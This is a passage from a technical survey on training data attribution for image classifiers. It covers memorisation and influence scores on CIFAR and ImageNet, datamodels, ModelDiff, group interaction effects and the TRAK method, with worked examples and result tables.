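| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80 per cent of pairs had a lower influence, and the two images in these pairs looked very similar but mostly came from different sets of photographs. Influence was established by retraining before anyone looked at the images, so it did not depend on visual resemblance, which is a poor way to judge an attribution method.

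As a check, Feldman and Zhang removed every training image in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most about 2 per cent of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. On the 888 test images in the pairs it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The removed images had therefore helped the network almost only on the test images paired with them.

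They also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on the random subsets. Just 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 before. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, including those missing from a subset, and had placed the memorised ones close to others of their class. Most of the 457 high-influence pairs from this version showed no visual similarity. This is further reason for caution about Koh and Liang's dog-versus-fish experiment, which also retrained only the last layer.

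### The long-tail explanation

Feldman had proposed a reason for this memorising in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). In his model, each class is a mixture of subtypes, a few common and many rare. Their frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution such as Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common subtype is a tenth as frequent as the first. The subtypes differ so much that a network can't classify one reliably without seeing an example of it.

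Suppose a fifth of all images belong to 10,000 rare subtypes, each making up one image in 50,000. A training set of 50,000 images will contain exactly one example each of about 3,700 of these subtypes. Those subtypes make up about 7 per cent of new images, and a network that does not memorise their single examples will get most of those images wrong.

Ideally, the network would memorise only the useful examples. But a lone image of a rare subtype can be statistically indistinguishable from an outlier or a labelling error, since nothing else in the training set resembles it. The network therefore has to fit the useless images as well to gain accuracy on rare subtypes.

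The theory predicts that many test images should depend on a single memorised training image. In both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the paired test images did. However, the measure is biased towards this result because it rarely detects groups of three or more interchangeable training images. If a test image had three such counterparts, each would have an influence of only 0.09, which is below the threshold. Two counterparts would have 0.3 each and would pass, so single examples do seem to outnumber pairs.

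Researchers can't count the subtypes in real photographs, which makes the premise hard to check. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to typical datasets. An alternative is to build a dataset with known rare cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) describes a task in which the digit 9 was rare, with 100 models trained on random 80 per cent subsets. The memorisation scores of the images containing a 9, measured as a reduction in loss, averaged 2.41, well above the usual training loss. The highest score was 80.38 and the standard deviation was 7.54, so a few images account for much of that average.

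### Wrong labels and duplicates

Even if all of Feldman and Zhang's measurements are right, the memorised images could still be mainly faults in the datasets, and some certainly are. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023), found images that appear more than once in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under different labels. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Towards Memorization Estimation* (2025), found CIFAR-100 pictures with conflicting labels such as "crab" and "spider". A network can't predict an arbitrary second label from the rest of the training set, so such images tend to get high memorisation scores without representing any rare subtype. *APEX* (2026) cites earlier work that separates unusual but valid images, which would become easier with more data, from noisy ones, which would not, a distinction the memorisation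 score does not make.

Wrong labels can't explain the high-influence pairs, because memorising a wrong label should not help with a correctly labelled test image. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) applies a similar score to networks trained without labels and reports that the ten CIFAR-10 images they memorise most overlap heavily with the ten that Feldman's score picks out. This is some evidence that those images are unusual regardless of their labels, though ten is a small sample.

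The more serious objection to the long-tail explanation is that CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. When one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, memorising helps only because of how the dataset was collected. Such pairs are fewer than a fifth of the total, but they have the largest influences, so they probably contribute more than a fifth of the 2.54 points. The long-tail explanation depends on the remaining pairs, which are more numerous but each have less influence.

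### Larger networks

*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) estimated memorisation scores for networks of many sizes, training each size on 400 random subsets. On CIFAR-100 the average score rose from ResNet-8 to ResNet-20 and then fell slightly up to ResNet-110. It fell because, once a network labels every training image correctly, its score for an image is one minus its accuracy when that image is left out, and larger networks keep improving on images they haven't seen. On ImageNet the networks never reached full training accuracy, and the average kept rising.

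As the networks grew, more images scored close to zero and more scored close to one, which the average doesn't show. Lukasik and colleagues write that larger models memorise most images less, but their counts for CIFAR-100 don't support "most". If changes below 0.05 are ignored, scores fell for 14.5 per cent of images and rose and then fell for 31.6 per cent, a total of 46.1 per cent. Scores rose throughout for 17.5 per cent, or for 29.8 per cent if changes below 0.1 are ignored. The images whose scores rose were often mislabelled or showed several things, such as a sunflower with a bee on it.

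The list of memorised images therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset. However, Feldman and Zhang found similar lists for ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet, with larger differences between networks whose accuracy differed more.

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, found a similar split when they widened a ResNet-18. The average score soon levelled off, while the highest scores kept rising. Deeper networks had lower scores, but the researchers caution that these networks were overfitting. The number of classes also had a strong effect. Images from the same ten CIFAR-100 classes scored higher when the network also had to learn the other 90. The researchers suggest that the network then has to learn more general features, which fit the unusual images less well. A simpler reason may be that a network choosing among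 100 labels is less likely to get an unseen image right, which alone raises the score. They trained only 250 networks, each on half the data, and the error for a single image could be as large as 0.13, so the overall distributions are more reliable than individual scores.

### Memorisation during training

Networks tend to learn memorised images last. Ravikumar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset, recorded when it learned each image, and compared these times with Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores. Across groups of images with similar scores, the average learning time rose almost linearly with the score.

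An image's loss, summed over the whole of training, can therefore substitute for its memorisation score. The two correlate at 0.79 on CIFAR-100 and 0.64 on ImageNet, and the sum takes about a ten-thousandth of the computation. The correlation falls to 0.40 among the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images and to 0.21 among the 50,000 most memorised ImageNet images. The summed loss separates memorised images from ordinary ones but ranks the memorised ones poorly. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, from the same group, replaces the loss with its gradient with respect to the pixels and stops early in training, which is about ten times faster again.

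How quickly a network memorises an image also depends on how many others it trains on. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, so that a network could only memorise them. The network needed fewer passes through the data when the training set was larger. Their fitted curve gives about 59 passes to reach 95 per cent training accuracy with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000. If the network stored each label separately, the number of passes would not depend on the size of the training set. Larger sets still needed fewer passes when random pixels replaced the photographs, and the cause is unknown.

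Twenty of these networks, trained on the same random labels from different starting weights, agreed on the training images but disagreed about new ones. Memorising arbitrary labels evidently doesn't lead different networks to give the same answers on new images. The effects of the high-influence pairs persist across thousands of runs, so they must depend on a real connection between the two images and their shared label.

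### Training networks to memorise less

If high accuracy requires memorisation, suppressing memorisation should lower accuracy. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra random label and trained an additional output layer to predict it from the network's final features. The layer can succeed only if those features identify individual images. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the layer's accuracy began to rise shortly before epoch 20 and reached about 70 per cent by the end of training.

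They then penalised the main network whenever the extra layer succeeded. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5 per cent. On CIFAR-100, with a wide ResNet, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples of its subtypes. CIFAR-100 does have fewer images per class than ImageNet, but the two experiments also used different kinds of network, so the dataset may not explain the different results.

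Distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one's outputs, is another exception. Lukasik and colleagues found that it lowered memorisation while raising test accuracy. When they distilled a ResNet-110 into a ResNet-32, 97 per cent of the images whose memorisation scores fell were from the group that larger networks memorise more, which includes many ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. The large network had trained on the same images as the small one, but its outputs still helped the small network avoid memorising many of the less useful images. Feldman's abstract model treats these images as indistinguishable from the useful ones.

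## Datamodels: predicting CIFAR-10 outputs from the choice of training images

Feldman and Zhang compared the accuracy of networks trained with and without an image. A regression fitted to the same kind of training runs can predict the output of a network trained on any subset of the images. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted one such regression, which they call a datamodel, for every image in CIFAR-10. A datamodel is a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for a complicated process, in this case training, so that people can inspect it. Its only input is the list of images that a network trained on, without their pixels or the network's gradients or weights.

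### Fitting the regression

The procedure first draws a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the training images, then trains a network on it from scratch and records the network's correct-class margin on the query image. The margin is the logit of the correct label minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the network is right. Logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for fish give a margin of 1 if the picture shows a dog and −2 if it shows a fish.

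After many repetitions, a linear regression predicts the margin from the subset's membership vector s, which has a 1 for each training image in the subset and a 0 for each one left out:

predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ_d s_d

For CIFAR-10, d is 50,000. The fit minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|), which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The penalty reflects an assumption that a prediction doesn't depend on every training image. An unpenalised regression on 300,000 networks predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than a penalised regression on 10,000.

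Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin over simpler outputs for statistical reasons. All the networks classified more than 30 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images the same way, either always correctly or always incorrectly, so a regression on correctness would have nothing to fit for those images. Least squares also works best when the noise is normally distributed. When they trained 200 networks on the same subset, the margins were close to normally distributed, but the loss and the probability of the correct label were not.

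The method reuses the same networks for every query, as in Feldman and Zhang's study. If the query is a training image, its regression uses only the subsets that exclude it.

### An example with three training images

Suppose the query is a photograph of a dog. The training set has two nearly identical photographs of a similar dog, A and B, and one of a cat with the same colouring, C. Three images have only eight subsets, so we can use them all and leave out the penalty.

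| Training images | Margin after training | Margin predicted by the regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1 | −0.25 |
| A | 2 | 1.25 |
| B | 2 | 1.25 |
| A and B | 2 | 2.75 |
| C | −2 | −1.25 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1.75 |

The best fit is −0.25 + 1.5 s_A + 1.5 s_B − s_C, with positive coefficients for the dogs and a negative one for the cat. A's coefficient is the average margin of the four networks trained with A (1.5) minus the average of the four trained without it (0). Feldman and Zhang used the same subtraction for their influence scores. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, when networks are trained on random halves of the data and the output is correctness, unpenalised regression gives those same scores in the limit, up to a constant factor. Their penalised regressions on margins predicted network outputs better than the influence scores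 on every measure they tried.

Each prediction in the table is off by 0.75 because either dog photograph is enough to teach the network this kind of dog, while the regression adds a fixed amount for each photograph in the training set. Removing A alone from the full set leaves the margin at 1, although A's coefficient is 1.5. Removing both A and B lowers the margin from 1 to −2, and the regression splits this drop of 3 equally between their coefficients.

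### Three million networks

*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* trains ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite photographs labelled by land use. The FMoW training set has 21,404 images.

| Share of the training set in each subset | CIFAR-10 networks | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 | FMoW networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
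| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | – |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 |

Training a network on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so training 300,000 networks took about 60 days of processor time. This is feasible for small images but not for ImageNet. Later methods such as TRAK estimate the same quantity from only a few networks.

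On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual ones. Two features of the test make this number look better than it would for a single prediction. First, the test pools 10,000 queries, so part of the correlation reflects that some images are easier than others, although the relationship was also linear for the three individual queries that Ilyas and colleagues plotted. Second, each "actual" margin is an average over 100 networks trained on the same subset, which removes most of the training noise. The noise that Vary and colleagues measured would keep even a perfect prediction well below a 0.99 correlation with single training runs. A datamodel therefore describes what a training procedure produces on average, and any one network may behave differently.

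The size of the subsets affects which images receive large coefficients. For a photograph of a plane against a blue sky, subsets containing 75 per cent of the training set always include many similar photographs, so the margin hardly changes and no single image receives a large coefficient. With 10 per cent subsets, these similar photographs are sometimes nearly all absent, and the regression spreads the resulting drop in the margin over them. For an unusual image that depends on two or three others, large subsets work better because small ones leave out too much else. A simulation with linear regression supported this reasoning. Datamodels from small subsets best predicted the effect of removing common features, while those from large subsets best predicted the effect of removing rare ones.

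### Predictions that depend on a few images

New random halves of the training set resemble the subsets used for fitting, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder test. They removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set and retrained 20 times without each group. They picked the groups using the datamodels' coefficients and three other methods. Predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW. Removing up to 2,560 images with coefficients of zero changed almost nothing, as predicted. When they removed 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the correlation stayed high, though with more scatter. The coefficients also predicted the effects of removal on a ResNet-18, but less accurately.

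They then searched for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify a given test image on average. For each of 300 test images, they removed training images in steps, starting with those with the largest coefficients, retrained 20 networks at each step and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin below zero. They increased each estimate by 20 per cent for safety, and networks retrained without that many images misclassified 92 per cent of the test images.

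For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough to cause misclassification (the paper's introduction says fewer than 200). For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. These are upper bounds, since a better search might find smaller sets. Removing 250 images takes out only half a per cent of the training set, but it can be a substantial change for a given query, because each class has only 5,000 training images and the largest coefficients tend to belong to the query's own class. Also, networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 misclassify about 7 per cent of the test set, and under the definition these images need no removals.

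Changing labels has a stronger effect than removing images. Relabelling the top 35 images as the query's most likely wrong class was enough to flip the prediction for half of the queries.

The best competing method required removing more than 600 images to flip a fifth of the predictions. Another competing method used influence functions computed only for the last layer of the network, a restriction that had also given poor results in Feldman and Zhang's experiment. We therefore can't infer from this comparison how well influence functions computed for the whole network with EK-FAC would have done.

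### Test images that are also in the training set

The training images with the largest positive coefficients usually look like the query and share its label. Those with the most negative coefficients also tend to look like the query but belong to another class, like the cat in the example. Some of the images with positive coefficients show the same object as the query. When a test set contains near-copies of training images, which is called train-test leakage, test accuracy overstates how well a network will do on new images.

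Ilyas and colleagues measured leakage in CIFAR-10 by showing nine crowd workers each test image beside ten training images selected by its datamodel. The workers marked any training image that showed exactly the same object or was a near-duplicate. For roughly 10 per cent of test images, more than half of the workers marked the same training image. There is no record of where the CIFAR-10 photographs came from, so nobody can check these judgements, and the method would miss any copy outside the ten candidates.

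The satellite photographs in FMoW allow a more objective test because they come with map coordinates. About 20 per cent of the test images lie within a quarter of a mile of a training image, even though the dataset's makers had removed duplicates. The training images with the ten largest coefficients included more of these neighbours than those found by the usual method, which looks for training images with similar activations in a trained network.

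### Groups of images that rely on the same training data

Each query's 50,000 coefficients also describe the query. Two images have similar descriptions if the same training images help and harm the predictions for them. Comparing descriptions is therefore another way to measure similarity between images, and it reflects a whole training procedure instead of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues compared the descriptions with a Gaussian kernel and grouped the test images of each class by similarity. The images in each cluster they show share a distinctive look, but the researchers judged this by eye.

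They tested a related analysis by retraining. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the coefficient vectors. Each resulting component is a weighted combination of training images. Test images at one end of a component tended to share a visible feature, such as a pose and colour scheme. Those at the other end had either the same feature with a different label or the same label without the feature.

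For three components picked at random from the top 50, the researchers removed the training images with the largest positive values and retrained. Margins fell for the 100 test images at the positive end and rose for the 100 at the negative end, while the average over the test set barely changed. Removing the training images with the most negative values had the opposite effect. So these components correspond to trade-offs in the training data, where some training images help one group of test images at the expense of another.

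The coefficient vectors also vary along many more directions than a network's internal activations. Ten components account for at least 90 per cent of the variation in the activations of a ResNet's last hidden layer, whereas 500 components account for only half of the variation in the coefficients. The researchers conclude that the coefficients are a richer description, but some of the extra variation may be estimation error, which would also spread over many directions.

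### ModelDiff

Each datamodel coefficient corresponds to a particular training image, so datamodels from two training procedures can be compared directly, unlike two networks' activations. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison to find features that networks rely on when trained with one procedure but not the other.

The method computes a datamodel for every test image under each procedure and scales each vector of coefficients to length 1. It then subtracts from the first procedure's vector the part that points along the second's. If the vectors for a test image are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.6, 0), so the second training image matters only under the first procedure. Principal component analysis of these remainders finds combinations of training images that matter for many test images under only one procedure. For each component, a person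 examines the test images that align best with it and looks for what they have in common.

That last step is a guess, so Shah and colleagues tested each guess by adding the suspected feature to other test images and measuring how far the probability of the label rose under each procedure. They compared three pairs of procedures:

- ResNet-18 networks trained on Living17, an animal dataset drawn from ImageNet, with and without data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images.
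- ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds, a task of telling landbirds from waterbirds, either from scratch or after earlier training on ImageNet.
- CIFAR-10 networks trained with a small learning rate and large batches, which makes the gradient steps less noisy, or with a large learning rate and small batches.

| Dataset | Feature added | Label | Change in probability, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
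| Living17 | Spider web | Spider | +11 with augmentation, +1 without |
| Living17 | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 with augmentation, +2 without |
| Waterbirds | Yellow square | Landbird | +12 from scratch, −4 after ImageNet |
| Waterbirds | Human face in the background | Landbird | +4 after ImageNet, −1 from scratch |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14 with low noise, +9 with high noise |
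| CIFAR-10 | Two high-contrast rectangles | Truck | +7 with low noise, +2 with high noise |

The paper gives slightly different numbers in different places (e.g. 11, 13 and 15 points for the spider web), but the direction of each difference is always the same, and the gaps widened as the added feature became stronger. The black-and-white patch raised the probability of "dog" considerably under both procedures, which differed only in the size of the increase.

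Several of these features are shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training set but not outside it. Augmentation raised accuracy on Living17 from 81 to 89 per cent but made the networks rely more on spider webs. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.9 to 89.1 per cent. It also removed one shortcut, the colour yellow, and added another, human faces. Accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes in shortcuts.

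The CIFAR-10 dog pictures were too small for looking at the test images to be enough, but the datamodels showed that black-and-white training images from other classes affected the predictions for these dogs only under the low-noise procedure. Shah and colleagues also found similar components when they used only test images on which the two procedures made the same prediction, so the method can detect differences that a comparison of predictions would miss. Using only a tenth of the networks gave similar results.

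### When the effects of training images add up

Predicting the effect of removing a group of images by adding up their scores assumes that each image's contribution doesn't depend on what else is in the training set. Influence functions make this assumption because they extrapolate linearly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that their estimate of a group's effect on a test loss is therefore the sum of the estimates for its members. The actual effects of retraining need not add up this way.

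*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) identifies two ways in which the sum of individual effects can fail to predict a group's effect, even when every individual effect is known exactly. In amplification, removing a group has a much larger effect than the sum. The two dog photographs in the example above are an extreme case. In cancellation, removing a group has a smaller effect than removing some of its members. In the two-point model from the first section, removing A lowers the output on the query by 4.5, but removing both A and B lowers it by only 2. The images with the largest individual effects therefore need not form the most influential group. In a regression example from the paper, the most influential pair consists of two points that do not rank highest individually.

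The example with three images suggests how this can be consistent with the correlation of 0.96 that datamodels achieved by adding coefficients. Like Feldman and Zhang's scores, a datamodel coefficient is an average over random subsets, so it includes part of an image's effect when its near-duplicates are absent. The coefficients of the two dog photographs add up to the correct effect for the pair, even though their leave-one-out effects add up to zero.

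Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tried to correct influence functions without retraining. For each training image z, let u be H⁻¹∇L(z), which gives the direction in which the weights move when z is removed, and let u_S be the sum of these vectors over a group S. If F is the test loss and H_F is its Hessian, their estimate of the change in F when S is removed from n images is

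(1/n) ∇F · u_S + (1/2n²) u_Sᵀ H_F u_S

The first part is the usual sum of influences. The second has one term, u_aᵀ H_F u_b, for each pair of images a and b in the group. For logistic regression, they prove that this term is the product of the model's errors on the two images and a measure of the images' similarity. Errors on images of the same class have the same sign, so the term is positive for similar images with the same label. Adding both to a training set then lowers the loss by less than the sum predicts. For similar images with different labels, the term is negative, and adding both lowers the loss by more than the sum predicts, because the pair helps the model locate the boundary between the classes. On CIFAR-10, the pairs of classes with the lowest average terms did contain images that looked alike.

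Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, including a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation for the plain sum ranged from high on MNIST to almost zero on the harder tasks. Adding the pair terms raised the correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. The researchers deliberately built groups of similar images, for which the plain sum is known to be inaccurate, so the gain could be smaller on random groups.

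The correction is also partial, because it accounts for the curvature of the test loss but still treats the movement of the weights as a sum. In the earlier example of removing 6 from the numbers 1, 2 and 6, it raises the estimated increase in the query's loss from 1 to 1.5, but the true increase is 2.625. For a linear model's raw output, H_F is zero, so the correction disappears even though amplification and cancellation still occur. An earlier method that expanded the movement of the weights to second order was unstable in the same experiments.

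Ignoring interactions between training images can be a problem when using attribution scores to choose training data. Heo and colleagues selected images for training small networks on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures. Choosing the images with the highest individual influence produced worse networks than choosing at random, because small selections came from only a few classes. When the scores included interactions between pairs of images, the selections were about as varied as random ones and gave a lower test loss than both other methods.

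Datamodels can also include interactions between training images. Any function of a subset equals a constant plus a term for each image, each pair, each triple and so on, and a linear datamodel keeps only the constant and the single-image terms. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a related expansion to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting it. Interaction terms are hard to add because there are so many of them, with 50,000 images forming about 1.25 billion pairs.

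*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the pairs by fitting decision trees to the outcomes and extracting the largest interactions from them. On CIFAR-10, the method identified both redundant training images, whose joint influence is less than the sum of their individual influences, and synergistic ones, whose joint influence is greater.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, instead represent the whole expansion as a small number of products, each with one factor per group of training data. They tested this on a reasoning task with 24 groups, which they had designed to contain strong interactions. One version, fitted to about 1,000 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, had 89 per cent less prediction error than a linear datamodel. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a language model on facts,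 where the share of variance explained rose from 0.579 to 0.668.

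## TRAK: attribution on ImageNet from a handful of models

Fitting datamodels for ImageNet from 30,000 trained networks takes about a year on one graphics processor. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), which Park and colleagues published together with the LDS, predicts outputs at least as well from 100 networks in about two days. It replaces each trained network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a quick estimate of leave-one-out effects since 1981.

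### From a network to a logistic regression

The first step is to choose an output to explain. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, TRAK uses

f = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For the dog photograph with a probability of 0.67, f is about 0.69. This output is close to the margin that datamodels predict, but it compares the correct logit with a smoothed maximum of the other logits instead of their exact maximum.

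With this choice, the cross-entropy loss equals ln(1 + e^(−f)), the loss of a two-class logistic regression. ImageNet's 1,000-way problem becomes a single two-way problem, the correct label against all the others. Treating each pair of classes as a separate problem would take about a million regressions.

The second step approximates f as a linear function of the weights w, close to the trained weights ŵ:

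f(z; w) ≈ f(z; ŵ) + ∇f(z; ŵ) · (w − ŵ)

The gradient ∇f(z; ŵ) is now a fixed list of numbers for each image z, so it can be used as the image's features in a logistic regression. The inner products of these gradients are the eNTK at the end of training, also called the after kernel.

TRAK takes gradients from the trained network because it has to estimate what the weights would be if one image were missing from training. A linear approximation is most accurate near the point where it is made, and the trained weights should be much closer to the weights being estimated than the random starting weights are. The gradients also change as the network learns. Park and colleagues cite evidence that a network's features change quickly early in training and then nearly settle, so a fixed kernel describes the later stage better. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the LDS was 0.100 with networks trained for one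 epoch, 0.265 after ten epochs and 0.308 after 25. The drawback is that TRAK doesn't model the early stage, when the training images affect the features most.

### Random projection

For ImageNet, TRAK compresses each ResNet-18 gradient from about 11 million numbers to k = 15,000 by multiplying it by a random matrix P:

φ(z) = Pᵀ ∇f(z; ŵ)

A small example shows why this roughly preserves inner products. The gradients (2, 1) and (1, 3) have inner product 5. We give each position a random sign, the same for both gradients, and add up each gradient's entries. If both signs are positive, the sums are 3 and 4, and their product is 12. If only the second sign is negative, the sums are 1 and −2, and their product is −2. The other two combinations of signs repeat these products, so the average is 5, the original inner product. Products of entries from different positions, such as 2 × 3, are positive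 as often as negative, so they cancel in the average.

A single draw is a poor estimate, but each column of P provides another, and the inner product of two compressed gradients sums these estimates. The sum is too large by a factor of k, which cancels later. Once that factor is removed, the typical error for gradients that are nearly at right angles is 1/√k times the product of their lengths, or about 0.8 per cent of that product for k = 15,000, regardless of the number of weights. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 extends this to a whole collection of vectors at once, with a k that grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

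When gradient descent takes very small steps, the linearised model's output on each image changes at a rate that depends on the gradients only through their inner products. Compression roughly preserves these inner products, so a model trained on the compressed gradients gives roughly the same outputs.

For a network with 300 million weights and k = 1,024, storing P would take over a terabyte, so Park and colleagues' software generates each random entry when needed and then discards it. Projecting one ResNet-18 gradient with a dense P still takes about 165 billion multiplications. *GraSS* (2025) describes alternatives that need less computation, including one that splits the projection into two smaller ones to match the structure of each layer's gradient.

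### One Newton step

Newton's method fits a model by repeatedly multiplying the gradient of the loss by the inverse Hessian and moving the weights accordingly. To estimate the effect of deleting an image from a logistic regression, TRAK starts at the weights fitted to all the images and takes one such step without that image. After some simplification, the score of training image zᵢ for query q is

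score = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

Here Φ is the matrix whose rows are the compressed gradients of all the training images, and pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of zᵢ. A positive score means zᵢ supports the correct label for q.

Without the inverse matrix and the factor 1 − pᵢ, the score would be φ(q) · φ(zᵢ), which approximates the after kernel. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions that many training gradients share, as the inverse Hessian does in an influence function. The factor 1 − pᵢ lowers the score of images that the network classifies confidently, because they contribute little to the gradient of the loss.

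Suppose the compressed gradients of two training images are A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 1), and the query's is (4, 1). The inner products with the query are 4 for A and 5 for B. Including (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ changes them to 3 and 1, so A now ranks higher. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, the final scores are 0.3 and 0.4, and B ranks higher again.

Park and colleagues measured what each factor contributes on CIFAR-2, the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The full method had an LDS of 0.499, which fell to 0.391 without 1 − pᵢ and to 0.056 without the inverse matrix. They dropped two other parts of the textbook formula, a denominator that made no difference and a set of weights inside the inverse matrix that reduced the LDS to 0.403.

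For a single network, this score is essentially an influence function that uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian and compressed gradients. TRAK is distinctive in practice because it covers every layer and still takes little enough compute to repeat for many networks.

### Averaging and sparsifying

TRAK next averages over M networks to smooth out training noise. Each network is trained on a random half of the training set, which also helps with near-duplicates, as it does for datamodels.

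TRAK's accuracy depends on how it averages across networks. It averages the factor 1 − pᵢ separately from the rest of the formula and then multiplies the two averages. On CIFAR-2, this gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging the complete scores and 0.120 for averaging the networks' kernels first and computing the scores once.

The last step, soft thresholding, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With a threshold of 0.2, scores of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.6 become 0.3, 0 and −0.4. Like the penalty in datamodels, the step assumes that a prediction depends on few training images. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 non-zero scores per query, since each class has about 1,300 training images. Soft thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with two classes.

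### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Park and colleagues computed the LDS with ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet. They drew 100 random halves of each training set, trained five networks on each half and averaged their outputs. The comparison includes TracIn, which measures gradient similarity by summing inner products of loss gradients over several checkpoints.

| Dataset | Method | Networks trained | Minutes on one processor | LDS |
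| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| CIFAR-10 | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| ImageNet | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet | TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet | Influence functions | 20 | Over 100,000 | 0.037 |

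With enough networks, datamodels score higher than they do in the table and overtake TRAK, so TRAK's advantage is in computing time. With 100 networks, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 rises to 0.413, which is more than half of the ceiling of about 0.77 given by Vary and colleagues' noise estimate for this test. The LDS on ImageNet is much lower, and without a similar noise estimate we can't tell how much of the shortfall is TRAK's error.

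The comparison with influence functions is less fair. Park and colleagues computed influence functions for the last layer only, using LiSSA, because including more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. When they also restricted TRAK to last-layer features, its LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.413 to 0.120, even with 100 networks. Most of the information about which images matter therefore comes from the gradients of earlier layers. The comparison also omits EK-FAC, which covers every layer.

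Two later methods, SOURCE and MAGIC, score higher than TRAK on CIFAR-10 by following each image's effect through the steps of training.

A good LDS also doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right. Among the images with non-zero datamodel coefficients, the rank correlation between those coefficients and TRAK's scores was only 0.26 with 100 networks, compared with 0.00 for TracIn and 0.03 for influence functions. The coefficients are noisy estimates themselves, but TRAK and datamodels still often disagree about which of two images matters more.

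### Removing the top-ranked images

Park and colleagues also searched for small sets of training images whose removal flips a prediction, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scores from 100 networks found such sets about as well as datamodels from 50,000 networks. This is stronger evidence than the LDS that the top-ranked images matter, because the test removes those images instead of a random half of the training set. For image classifiers, they ran this test only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the highest-scoring images mostly resemble the query and share its label, but the resemblance is judged by eye.

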